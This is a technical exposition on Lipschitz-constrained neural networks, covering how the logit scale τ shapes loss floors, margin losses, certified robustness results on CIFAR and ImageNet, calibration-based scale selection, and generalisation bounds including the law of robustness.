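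A network with finite logits at the training inputs can still change steeply between them. Kanai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by passing the logits through tanh before softmax, which bounds them for any weights. The networks stayed vulnerable when the values entering tanh were large, because the growth had moved from the softmax inputs to the tanh inputs.

Béthune and colleagues observed this growth in an ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST. Validation accuracy was above 98% after one epoch and hardly changed afterwards, but the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices grew fivefold over 25 epochs. The growth was greater with the Adam optimiser than with gradient descent with momentum, even though Adam used a smaller learning rate.

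### The loss floor of a 1-Lipschitz network

Fixing Λ at 1 stops the growth and puts a floor under the loss. Consider a network with a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other, and take one example of each class a distance D apart. The two scores can differ by at most D. Because the logistic loss is convex, the lowest average loss comes from splitting that difference equally, with scores of D/2 and −D/2. If the loss multiplies scores by τ, the average loss over the pair is at least

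log(1 + exp(−τD/2))

For D = 1 this gives:

| τ | Lowest possible loss | Probability of the correct class | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.079 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |

The classifier is the same in every row. It gets both examples right, and its certified radius is the largest possible, half the distance between them. The loss of 0.474 is due to the choice of τ, not poor training.

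The minimum loss is higher with more classes. Suppose each of K classes has one example, all examples are a distance D apart, and the network has K logits with Λ = 1 in ℓ2. By symmetry, the loss is lowest when each example's true logit is D/√2 above the rest, where it equals log(1 + (K − 1)exp(−τD/√2)).

| Classes | Lowest loss at D = 1, τ = 1 | Loss of equal probabilities | τ needed for a loss of 0.1 |
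|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 2.30 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.91 | 4.61 | 9.7 |

Multiplying the logits of a 1-Lipschitz network by τ is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant of Λ = τ. This is because τf ranges over all τ-Lipschitz functions as f ranges over all 1-Lipschitz functions, and the loss depends only on τf. For a network with Lipschitz constant Λ, the exponent in the two-class floor becomes −τΛD/2, so the floor depends on τ and Λ only through their product.

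Solving the same formula for Λ gives the rate at which an unconstrained network must steepen as its loss falls. With τ = 1 and D = 1, an average loss of 0.01 on the pair requires Λ of at least 9.2, and a loss of 0.0001 requires at least 18.4. Each tenfold reduction in the loss adds about 4.6/D to the required Λ. Béthune and colleagues prove that as the training loss approaches zero, Λ grows without bound, and so does the norm of at least one weight matrix.

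The meaning of τ also depends on the input scale, so a value taken from a paper is hard to interpret without knowing that scale. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies D by 255, so τ = 1 on the larger scale corresponds to τ = 255 on the smaller one.

### How τ trades accuracy against radius

A small τ does more than raise the loss. It can change which classifier has the lowest loss. Put two classes on a line, with 90% of class A at 0 and 10% at 2, and with 90% of class B at 3 and 10% at 1. Positive scores mean class A. The 1-Lipschitz scores that minimise the logistic loss are:

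| τ | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Score at 2 | Score at 3 | Accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.39 | −0.61 | 100% | 0% |

At τ = 1, the best score is a straight line that gives the large groups wide margins and misclassifies both small groups. The loss has a slope of 0.18 for each correctly classified example in the large groups and 0.62 for each misclassified example, but the large groups are nine times the size of the small ones, so they outweigh the mistakes. At τ = 10, the slope is close to zero for examples with comfortable margins, so the misclassified examples dominate the gradient. The best classifier gets every example right only when τ exceeds log 17 ≈ 2.83.

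As τ approaches zero, the logistic loss becomes linear in the score, so its gradient with respect to the score has the same size for every example. Béthune and colleagues show that the minimiser then has the highest mean certified radius, with the radii of wrong predictions counted as negative. They also prove that this classifier's error can be arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes do not overlap.

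They measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 using convolutional networks with 1.6 million parameters, orthogonal weights and GroupSort activations. They trained the networks for 300 epochs without data augmentation. The table gives certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii and, in the last column, accuracy under a projected gradient attack.

| τ | No attack | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Attacked, 108/255 |
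|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 38.8% |

The best τ falls as the radius grows, from 8 for plain accuracy to 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three certified radii. At radius 108/255, accuracy under attack is highest at τ = 2, while certified accuracy is highest at τ = 0.5. True robust accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures, which are 13.1% and 44.3% at τ = 4. The table therefore shows that more robustness can be proved when τ is small, but not that the network itself is more robust.

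In a separate experiment with data augmentation, Béthune and colleagues tuned the loss for accuracy, and a 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. The network had no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default τ = 1.

To test whether the constraint limits what a network can fit, they also replaced the labels of CIFAR-100 with random ones. A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and τ = 256 fitted 99.96% of the training labels, although its computed Lipschitz bound was only 1.002. It certified 38.2% of the training images at radius 36/255. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, no better than guessing, so a certificate at a training image doesn't show that the network generalizes.

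### Losses that control the margin

Raising τ lets the network fit more examples, but it also removes the incentive to widen a margin that is already positive. Most losses for 1-Lipschitz networks restore that incentive up to a chosen point. A common one subtracts an offset ξ from the true class's logit, divides all logits by a temperature t = 1/τ, applies cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. For two classes this is

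t · log(1 + exp((ξ − margin)/t))

The gradient with respect to the original logits is p − e_y, with p computed from the shifted and divided logits, so the loss constant stays √2 for every t. Without the final multiplication by t, it would be √2/t, or 14.1 at t = 0.1. The offset sets the margin at which the slope has fallen to half its maximum, and t sets how sharply it falls there. For a target radius ε and Λ = 1, the natural choice is ξ = √2ε, the offset used in Lipschitz-margin training.

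As t approaches zero, this loss becomes the **hinge loss**, max(0, m − margin), with m = ξ. Gradient descent on the hinge loss raises the true logit and lowers the largest wrong one, with a gradient of constant size until the margin reaches m and zero after that. The hinge loss also has Lipschitz constant √2. Unlike cross-entropy, it can reach exactly zero with finite logits, so it does not push an unconstrained network's logits to keep growing once every margin exceeds m.

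Béthune and colleagues also use a combined loss called HKR, which is −margin + α · max(0, m − margin). As the margin grows, the loss falls at a rate of 1 + α below m and 1 above it, so a wider margin always lowers the loss. This is harmless when Λ is fixed, but an unconstrained network diverges. In the random-label experiment, HKR with α = 256 and m = 36/255 raised the share of training images certified at 36/255 from 38.2% to 91%, with almost the same accuracy.

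**GloRo's extra class** affects the loss through its probability instead of a fixed cutoff. For the example network at ε = 0.1, the extra class has a logit of 0.9 and a probability of 0.098, which raises the loss from 0.124 to 0.227. Because the extra logit changes with the leading competitor's logit, the competitor's gradient rises to 0.065 + 0.098 = 0.163. If Λ is trainable, the extra class also adds a gradient that reduces Λ, in proportion to the class's probability. Both effects shrink as the prediction becomes safe.

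**Logit annealing** comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They start from the observation that a Lipschitz network cannot widen every margin at once, as the four groups on the line illustrate. A loss that keeps rewarding wide margins spends the network's limited slope on examples that no longer need it. Their loss is

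−t(1 − p_y)^β log p_y

where p again includes the offset and temperature. The factor (1 − p_y)^β shrinks the loss for examples with large margins. Near p_y = 1, it multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by about (1 + β)(1 − p_y)^β. For β = 1 the annealed gradient is slightly larger than that of cross-entropy on confident mistakes, and the loss constant works out at 1.48 instead of 1.41.

The example network shows how these losses differ. Dividing its logits by 2.83 makes Λ equal to 1 and leaves its certified radius at 0.625. With t = 0.1 and β = 1, the slope of each loss in the true class's logit has magnitude:

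| Loss | Target radius 0.5 | Target radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, no offset | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Temperature with offset | 0.167 | 0.996 |
| Hinge | 0 | 1 |
| Logit annealing | 0.053 | 1.015 |

The network has already met the smaller target, and annealing cuts the remaining pressure there to a third. It has not met the larger target, and all three losses with a target apply about full pressure there.

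Lai and colleagues found that the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward proportional to the margin, and 0.284 with annealing. But on CIFAR-10, annealing lowered the certified accuracy of their medium-sized network at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%, although accuracy without attack rose.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lai and colleagues built BRONet with this loss and orthogonal convolutions. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report higher figures with much larger networks. Their loss, EMMA, adjusts the wrong classes' logits during training. All radii in the table are in ℓ2. "Generated" means that the training data included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

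| Data set | Network | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68M | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
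| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These radii are small. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ2 change of 36/255 can move one pixel value by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a step each.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255, compared with 37.6% for BRONet. Adding generated data raised the smaller BRONet to 40.7%, removing much of LipNeXt's lead. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt of the same size for radius 1. It certified 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its accuracy without attack was 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the LipNeXt trained for 36/255. The two LipNeXt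 networks have the same architecture, so the 16-point difference comes from the training settings, chiefly the target radius in the loss.

This makes rankings at one radius hard to interpret. Without generated data, the almost-orthogonal network AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, higher than either network in the table, but it classifies only 71.6% of images correctly without attack. At the same radius, LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has higher certified accuracy than the 256-million version, 45.9% compared with 43.3%, but lower accuracy without attack. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger network's lower certified accuracy to overfitting on a small data set. As Béthune and colleagues argue, a fair comparison needs the whole curve of accuracy against robustness for each design, not one training run.

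### Choosing the scale by calibration

*LiST* (2026) automatically chooses the scale of the logits to calibrate the network's probabilities. In a calibrated network, for example, 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 are correct. The usual way to calibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by the number T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. A T above 1 means that the network was overconfident.

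A 1-Lipschitz network with τ = 1, by contrast, tends to be underconfident. In the two-example case above, it is always right but assigns the correct class a probability of only 0.622. Dividing the logits by a T below 1 corrects the probabilities but, like any rescaling, leaves the certified radii unchanged.

*LiST* therefore adjusts the constant during training. After each epoch it fits T on held-out data and updates the network's allowed Lipschitz constant L:

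L ← L/T

The method raises the Lipschitz constant L when the network is underconfident and lowers it when the network is overconfident, until the temperature T settles at 1. In the reported runs, L first rose and then fell, and it reached the same final value from four different starting values. The method then fixes L and adds the held-out data to the training set.

Training one network with L = 1, fitting T once and using 1/T as the constant can give far too small a value, because a network trained with a larger constant learns a different classifier. In the paper's experiment, this method would give about 1.85, whereas networks trained with different constants were best calibrated at about 32. The paper attributes the difference to the 1-Lipschitz network's much lower accuracy, which makes its calibrated probabilities less extreme, so its logits need less scaling.

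Calibration gives a clear stopping rule, but the rule does not depend on a perturbation radius, so the constant it selects may not suit the radius an application requires. *LiST* handles this with the offset ξ. Each value of ξ gives a different calibrated network, and varying ξ traces a curve of accuracy against robustness.

### Segmentation

The right scale also depends on what one certifies. In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and one perturbation has to serve for all of them. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, use this to bound the number of pixels that an attack can change. If pixel i has certified ℓ2 radius r_i, changing a set of pixels requires

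Σ r_i² ≤ ε²

where the sum runs over that set. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding them until the budget runs out gives the worst case. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, all correctly classified with radius 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 can change at most 100 pixels. Checking each pixel separately at radius 0.1 would certify none of them.

Small margins therefore do less harm here than in image classification, which suggests that a larger τ may be worthwhile. The right measure for comparing values of τ is the certified pixel accuracy of the whole image, not the share of pixels that pass separately.

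### A procedure for picking τ

1. Fix the input scale, the norm and the radius ε that the application needs. Keep Λ at 1 so that τ alone sets the scale.
2. Train networks with τ increasing by factors of two, for instance from 0.25 to 256 for pixels between 0 and 1. If the loss is not multiplied by t, halve the learning rate whenever τ doubles, as Béthune and colleagues recommend, because the gradient grows with τ.
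3. Measure accuracy and certified accuracy at ε on validation images. Plot one against the other, with a point for each τ, and discard any network that another beats on both.
4. Choose from the remaining points according to how much accuracy the application can give up for certification. If the best point is at the end of the range, extend the range. Then measure the chosen network once on separate test images.
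5. Repeat the sweep for each architecture or loss under comparison, including its offset or margin.

A single run that gradually changes τ can replace part of the sweep. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues trained networks at a fixed τ for 200 epochs, then gradually doubled or halved it over another 200. The final trade-off depended on the last value of τ, not the first. Two networks that went from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 2 reached validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2%, respectively, and agreed on 93.5% of the validation images. Networks with a large τ needed more epochs to settle, so τ has to change slowly enough at large values.

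Loss values cannot be used to choose τ, because the floor changes with τ even when the classifier stays the same. Multiplying the loss by t does not make the values comparable. For two examples a distance of 1 apart, the floor after this rescaling would still be 0.474 at τ = 1 and 0.000002 at τ = 20. Within a run at fixed τ, the loss is still a useful measure of progress if it is compared with the floor for that τ rather than with zero.

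## Bounds on expected loss and on generalisation

Averaging the bound for a single input over the data distribution gives the form that Cisse and colleagues state:

expected worst-case loss ≤ expected loss + λΛε

For cross-entropy, the second sharper bound also holds when ℓ is replaced by the mean loss. The expression log(1 + exp(√2Λε)(exp(ℓ) − 1)) is concave in ℓ, so its average is at most its value at the mean loss. The bound therefore requires only the mean loss, not the individual losses. If the mean loss is 0.1 and √2Λε is 0.4, the simple bound is 0.5 and the sharper one is 0.146.

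The expected loss is an average over a distribution that nobody observes in full. We can estimate it on test data or bound it using the training loss.

### When the data shift

Inputs can also change without an attacker, for example when a new camera makes images slightly darker. Suppose the inputs move by at most ρ on average and their labels stay the same. Pair each old input x with its new version x′. The loss changes by at most λΛ‖x′ − x‖ for each pair, and averaging over the pairs gives

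expected loss after the shift ≤ expected loss before + λΛρ

The bound holds for any pairing of the two distributions, so the true pairing need not be known and ρ can be the Wasserstein distance between them. Because the labels are fixed, only inputs with the same label may be paired.

A limit on the average movement allows a larger increase in mean loss than the same limit on every input. Suppose all the data are copies of the example input. Moving every copy by 0.1 raises the mean cross-entropy by at most 0.039. Moving 5% of the copies by 2 and leaving the rest in place gives the same average movement but can raise the mean by 0.144, because the moved copies reach a region where the network assigns high probability to a wrong class. Both increases are below the bound λΛρ = 0.4.

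The sharper bounds do not hold if ρ replaces ε. At ρ = 0.1, the second sharper bound is 0.180, but the mean loss after moving 5% of the copies is 0.268.

The condition on labels is also necessary, because changing the example's label from the first class to the third raises its loss by 3 without moving the input.

### Covering the input space

Training loss is usually lower than expected loss, because training chooses the weights to suit the training examples. A generalisation bound limits this gap. Cisse and colleagues restate one by Xu and Mannor (2012), which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples:

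expected loss ≤ training loss + λΛγ + M√((2KN log 2 + 2 log(1/δ))/n)

Here K is the number of classes and M is the largest possible loss. N is a covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius γ/2 that together contain every possible input.

The argument divides the inputs into N cells, each at most γ across, and groups the examples in each cell by label. Two examples in the same group have losses that differ by at most λΛγ. If each group's share of the training examples equalled its probability, the training loss would therefore differ from the expected loss by at most λΛγ. The last term allows for differences between these shares and probabilities, and it grows with the number of groups.

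That number is enormous for images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and balls in ℓ∞ are cubes, so covering all images with pixel values from 0 to 1 takes 10⁷⁸⁴ cubes of side 0.1. With Λ = 1 and λ = 2, the middle term is 0.2, but reducing the last term to 0.1M would take about 10⁷⁸⁷ training images, and MNIST has 60,000.

Larger cells do not make the bound useful. With cubes of side 0.5, there are still about 10²³⁶ cells. A single cube of side 1 reduces the last term to 0.018M for δ = 0.05, but the middle term is then 2, nearly as large as the loss of 2.30 from assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Lowering Λ to 0.1 would reduce the middle term to 0.2, but then no logit could vary by more than 0.1 over all possible images, and the training loss on equally common classes would be at least 2.20.

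Real images occupy only a small part of the cube, so fewer cells would be enough. But even if the images lay on a ten-dimensional surface, covering them would take around 10¹⁰ cells of side 0.1.

The dependence on dimension is typical of bounds that assume only a Lipschitz constant. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* cites a general bound for Lipschitz functions that shrinks as n^(−1/d) for n examples and input dimension d. With d = 784, halving this bound takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples, compared with four times as many for a bound that shrinks as 1/√n.

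### Rademacher complexity

Bounds of the second kind measure the set of functions that a network can represent instead of the space of inputs. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a set G of functions on examples z_1, …, z_n is

R(G) = the average, over random signs s_i, of the largest (1/n) Σ s_i g(z_i) for g in G

where each sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well the functions can match random noise. A set with only one function has complexity 0, and a set that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the examples has complexity 1.

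Wu Fung and Berkels use a standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all networks in the set at once:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R(losses) + 4M√(2 log(4/δ)/n)

R(losses) is the complexity of the functions that map each example to its loss. For a network with a single score, the loss constant enters through a contraction inequality:

R(losses) ≤ λR(scores)

The proof replaces the loss by λ times the score, one example at a time. Averaging over the sign of one example gives a term with two functions, f for the sign +1 and f′ for the sign −1, to which the example contributes half the difference between their losses. This difference is at most λ|f − f′|. Since f and f′ can swap places, the absolute value is unnecessary, and removing it leaves exactly what the example would contribute if its loss were λ times its score. For the logistic loss λ = 1, so the losses are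 no more complex than the scores.

With several logits, the difference in loss is at most λ‖z − z′‖, and this norm cannot be replaced by a signed difference as it can with a single logit. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence*, note that the usual Rademacher complexity has no contraction principle for vector outputs. A common remedy is an inequality by Maurer (2016), which gives each logit its own random signs and multiplies the bound by √2. Cross-entropy has Lipschitz constant √2 in ℓ2, so the total factor is 2. If each of K logits has complexity R, the losses have complexity at most 2KR, or 20R for ten classes.

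Wu Fung and Berkels take another route and cover the set of output vectors that their networks can produce on the training inputs. For a network with p parameters and outputs no longer than C, the complexity term in their final bound is at least

8λC√(p/n)

With 10,000 parameters, 60,000 examples, C = 10 and λ = √2, the bound is 46. Reducing it to 1 would take at least 128 million examples. The bound is still too loose to be useful at realistic sizes, but it is far tighter than the one obtained by covering the input space.

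**Worst-case loss.** A linear classifier shows what an attacker adds to the complexity. Let the score be w·x, the label c = ±1 and the loss logistic. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers c(w·x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss applied to

c(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

and contraction still applies with λ = 1. The new term adds at most ε/(2√n) times the largest allowed ‖w‖₁ to the complexity. If training limits the ℓ2 length of w to 1, its ℓ1 norm can still reach √d. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) study this case and show that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless the ℓ1 norm of the weights is limited. For 3,072 inputs, 50,000 examples and ε = 8/255, the addition is only about 0.004.

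Deep networks have no such formula for the worst perturbation, but adding λΛε to any ordinary generalisation bound gives a bound on the expected worst-case loss in terms of the training loss.

### A path-norm bound on ImageNet

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* proves a Rademacher bound that covers standard residual networks and evaluates it on ImageNet. The bound on the average gap between expected and training loss is a product of three numbers. The first depends on the depth, the input and output sizes, and the number of training images, and is 0.088 for ResNet-18 with 1.27 million images. The second is the loss constant, √2. The third is the path norm, here summed over all outputs, and is 1.3 × 10³⁰. The bound is therefore about 1.6 × 10²⁹.

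The training loss of such networks is typically between 1 and 2, so a useful bound would be around 1, which would require a path norm of about 10 or less. The paper puts the gap at roughly 30 orders of magnitude. For ResNet-34 and deeper networks, the path norm was too large to store in the 32-bit number format.

More data would not help, because the bound shrinks as 1/√n and would need over 10⁵⁸ times as many images. A better loss constant would help even less, since replacing 2 by √2 lowers the bound by about 0.15 of an order of magnitude.

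The construction makes the bound loose in at least two ways. The path norm sums over all paths as if one input could activate them all, but each image activates only some. It also counts all nine inputs to a max-pooling window, although only one passes through.

The bound is smaller for sparse networks. In the paper's experiment, the smallest weights of ResNet-18 were repeatedly removed and the rest retrained. After 19 rounds the path norm had fallen from about 10³⁰ to 10¹⁷, which reduces the bound by 13 orders of magnitude, to about 10¹⁶. For the first 11 rounds, accuracy on test images was higher than for the full network.

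### Compressible networks

Removing weights can reduce robustness if it concentrates the remaining weight in a few neurons or directions. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in networks that are easy to compress.

A vector is compressible if its k largest entries make up nearly all of its norm. Dropping the other entries loses a share η of the norm. The spread β measures how much the k remaining entries differ in size, and is defined so that the kth largest is 1 − β times the largest. For k = 2, the vectors (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 14% of their ℓ1 norm, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0.

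One can delete whole neurons from a layer if the ℓ1 norms of its weight matrix's rows satisfy the definition, and can replace the weight matrix with one of low rank if its singular values satisfy it.

The theory assumes a fully connected ReLU network without biases, whose hidden layers all have width h. For the bound on the loss, it also assumes two classes, a single score and the logistic loss, so λ = 1. The result is

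expected worst-case loss ≤ expected loss + ε · L̂ · ‖C‖

where L̂ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers and C contains the output weights. The norm of C is ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks.

Compressibility enters through L̂. For ℓ2 attacks, the spectral norm of each layer satisfies

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − β) · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. To see why, note that each of the k largest singular values is at least 1 − β times the largest, and that together they make up a share 1 − η of the total. The largest is therefore at most (1 − η)/(1 − β) times the total divided by k, and the total is at most √h‖W‖_F.

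For ℓ∞ attacks, row norms replace singular values, and √h becomes √(hk_r) + hη_r, where k_r and η_r describe how compressible each row is. Sparsity within the rows therefore lowers the ℓ∞ bound but does not affect the ℓ2 bound.

L̂ multiplies these layer bounds together with alignment factors, which are below 1 when the strongest directions of neighbouring layers do not line up. Computing a factor exactly means maximising over every combination of active ReLUs. Barsbey and colleagues instead use an approximate search, which can miss the maximum, so its results are estimates rather than guarantees. Setting the factors to 1 would keep the bound valid.

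For a fixed Frobenius norm, a smaller k raises the formula's upper bound on the spectral norm but does not necessarily make the layer more sensitive. The bound can even exceed the Frobenius norm, which the spectral norm never does. For the matrix [[1, 1], [3, −3]] and k = 1, the formula gives 4.74, while the Frobenius norm is 4.47 and the spectral norm is 4.24.

A lower bound in the paper's appendix is stronger evidence for the mechanism:

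‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hη²)/k) · ‖W‖_F

With h = 400, k = 10 and η = 0.01, the spectral norm is at least 0.31 times the Frobenius norm, compared with 0.05 times if all the singular values were equal. For a fixed Frobenius norm, concentrating the weight in a few directions therefore makes a layer more sensitive.

Barsbey and colleagues compared the bound with the measured increase in loss for networks trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had two hidden layers of 300 units, and the rank of these layers was varied. The bound was about ten times the measured increase, but the correlation between the two was 0.947.

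They then fine-tuned two pretrained image transformers, a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, with a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer neurons. The attacks were bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column shows how much the attacks raised the Swin network's loss.

| Penalty strength | ViT, no attack | ViT, attacked | Swin, no attack | Swin, attacked | Swin, loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
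| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% | 0.517 |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% | 0.726 |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% | 0.792 |

The strongest penalty lowered the Swin network's ordinary accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and its accuracy under attack by 30 points. These results support the general idea, but they don't test the theorem, because it doesn't cover attention layers.

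The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks, after adversarial training, and when a CIFAR-10 classifier used features from a compressible network trained on CIFAR-100. Compressibility also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many inputs. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weight made networks more vulnerable to ordinary attacks, but not to universal ones. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the hidden weights by a constant only rescales the logits, so a larger norm affects training much as a larger τ does, without favouring any direction.

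A weak version of the standard sparsity penalty slightly improved robustness, probably because it also shrinks the weights. Sparsity within rows offset some of the harm from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks but gave no such benefit for low-rank layers under ℓ2 attacks, as the two formulas predict.

### Uses for a loose bound

Barsbey and colleagues say they deliberately gave up some tightness for a formula whose parts can be interpreted and acted on. They tried several changes that the formula suggests, including two that improved robustness in compressed networks. The first reduced the spread among each layer's largest filters during training and pruned every layer to the same η, instead of removing the same share of filters from each. The second penalised alignment between neighbouring layers. Regularisers like these use the bound only for the direction in which to change the weights,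 so its size matters little.

A second claim is that a loose bound can still put networks in the right order. The correlation of 0.947 supports this for networks that differ only in rank. The evidence for generalisation is more mixed. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* cites two experimental comparisons from 2020 in which path norms tended to rise with the generalisation error, while products of layer norms tended to fall as it rose. Both quantities give valid bounds, but sorting networks by the product would often have put them in the wrong order.

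Path norms are also unreliable for comparing networks of different depths, as one of the two comparisons found for simple fully connected networks. In the paper's own measurements, a version of the path norm that squares the weights rose from 250 for ResNet-18 to 8.9 × 10¹⁰ for ResNet-152, although larger networks often generalise better in practice. Loose bounds therefore seem more useful for comparing variants of one architecture than for choosing between architectures.

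### Fitting noise requires a large constant

The bounds so far are better when Λ is small. A converse result, the law of robustness, limits how small Λ can be if a network fits noisy training data too closely. Bubeck and Sellke proved it for squared loss, and Das and colleagues extended their method to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared loss and cross-entropy. For every loss in this family, the best possible prediction is the average label given the input.

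For cross-entropy, the average of the one-hot labels is the vector of true class probabilities. Its expected loss is a noise floor that no function can beat on new data. With two classes and 10% of labels flipped at random, the floor is 0.325. A network overfits by κ if its training loss is more than κ below the floor. Up to constants, the theorem states that, with high probability, every such network satisfies

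L ≥ κ√(nd) / (K√(p log(1 + √K/κ)))

for n examples, d inputs, K classes and p parameters. L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to probabilities. Since softmax has constant 1/2, the constant Λ of the logits must be at least 2L.

The result has several conditions:

- The inputs come from a mixture of a limited number of distributions on which Lipschitz functions vary little. A function with constant L must typically stay within about L/√d of its average, as it does for a Gaussian whose d coordinates each have variance 1/d.
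- The weights are bounded, and the outputs change at a limited rate as the weights change.
- Every class has at least some fixed positive probability at every input, so the labels are always noisy. The predicted probabilities must also stay away from zero.
- Both n and p are large enough.

The last condition requires at least 2.6 billion examples when the general theorem is applied to cross-entropy with ten classes, κ = 0.1 and 95% confidence. Das and colleagues also derive a stronger bound specifically for cross-entropy.

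To get below the noise floor, a network's outputs must match the random part of the training labels. A function with a small L varies little across typical inputs, so it is unlikely to match this noise by chance. Ignoring constants, the probability that one fixed function does so is about exp(−ndκ²/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndκ²/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

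Larger networks can therefore fit the same noise more smoothly. For a data set the size of MNIST, increasing the number of parameters from 100,000 to nd, which is about 47 million, lowers the minimum L by a factor of about 22. Bubeck and Sellke used this to explain experiments in which larger networks were more robust after adversarial training. But the theorem gives only a necessary condition, so a large network can still have a large Lipschitz constant. The theorem also gives no lower bound on L for a network whose training loss stays at or above the noise floor.

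Making a network large enough to fit the data smoothly worsens some generalisation bounds. With p = nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, the complexity term in Wu Fung and Berkels's bound is at least 8λC√d. Here λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and C is the largest output length. For cross-entropy on MNIST, λ = √2 and d = 784, so the term is at least 317C.
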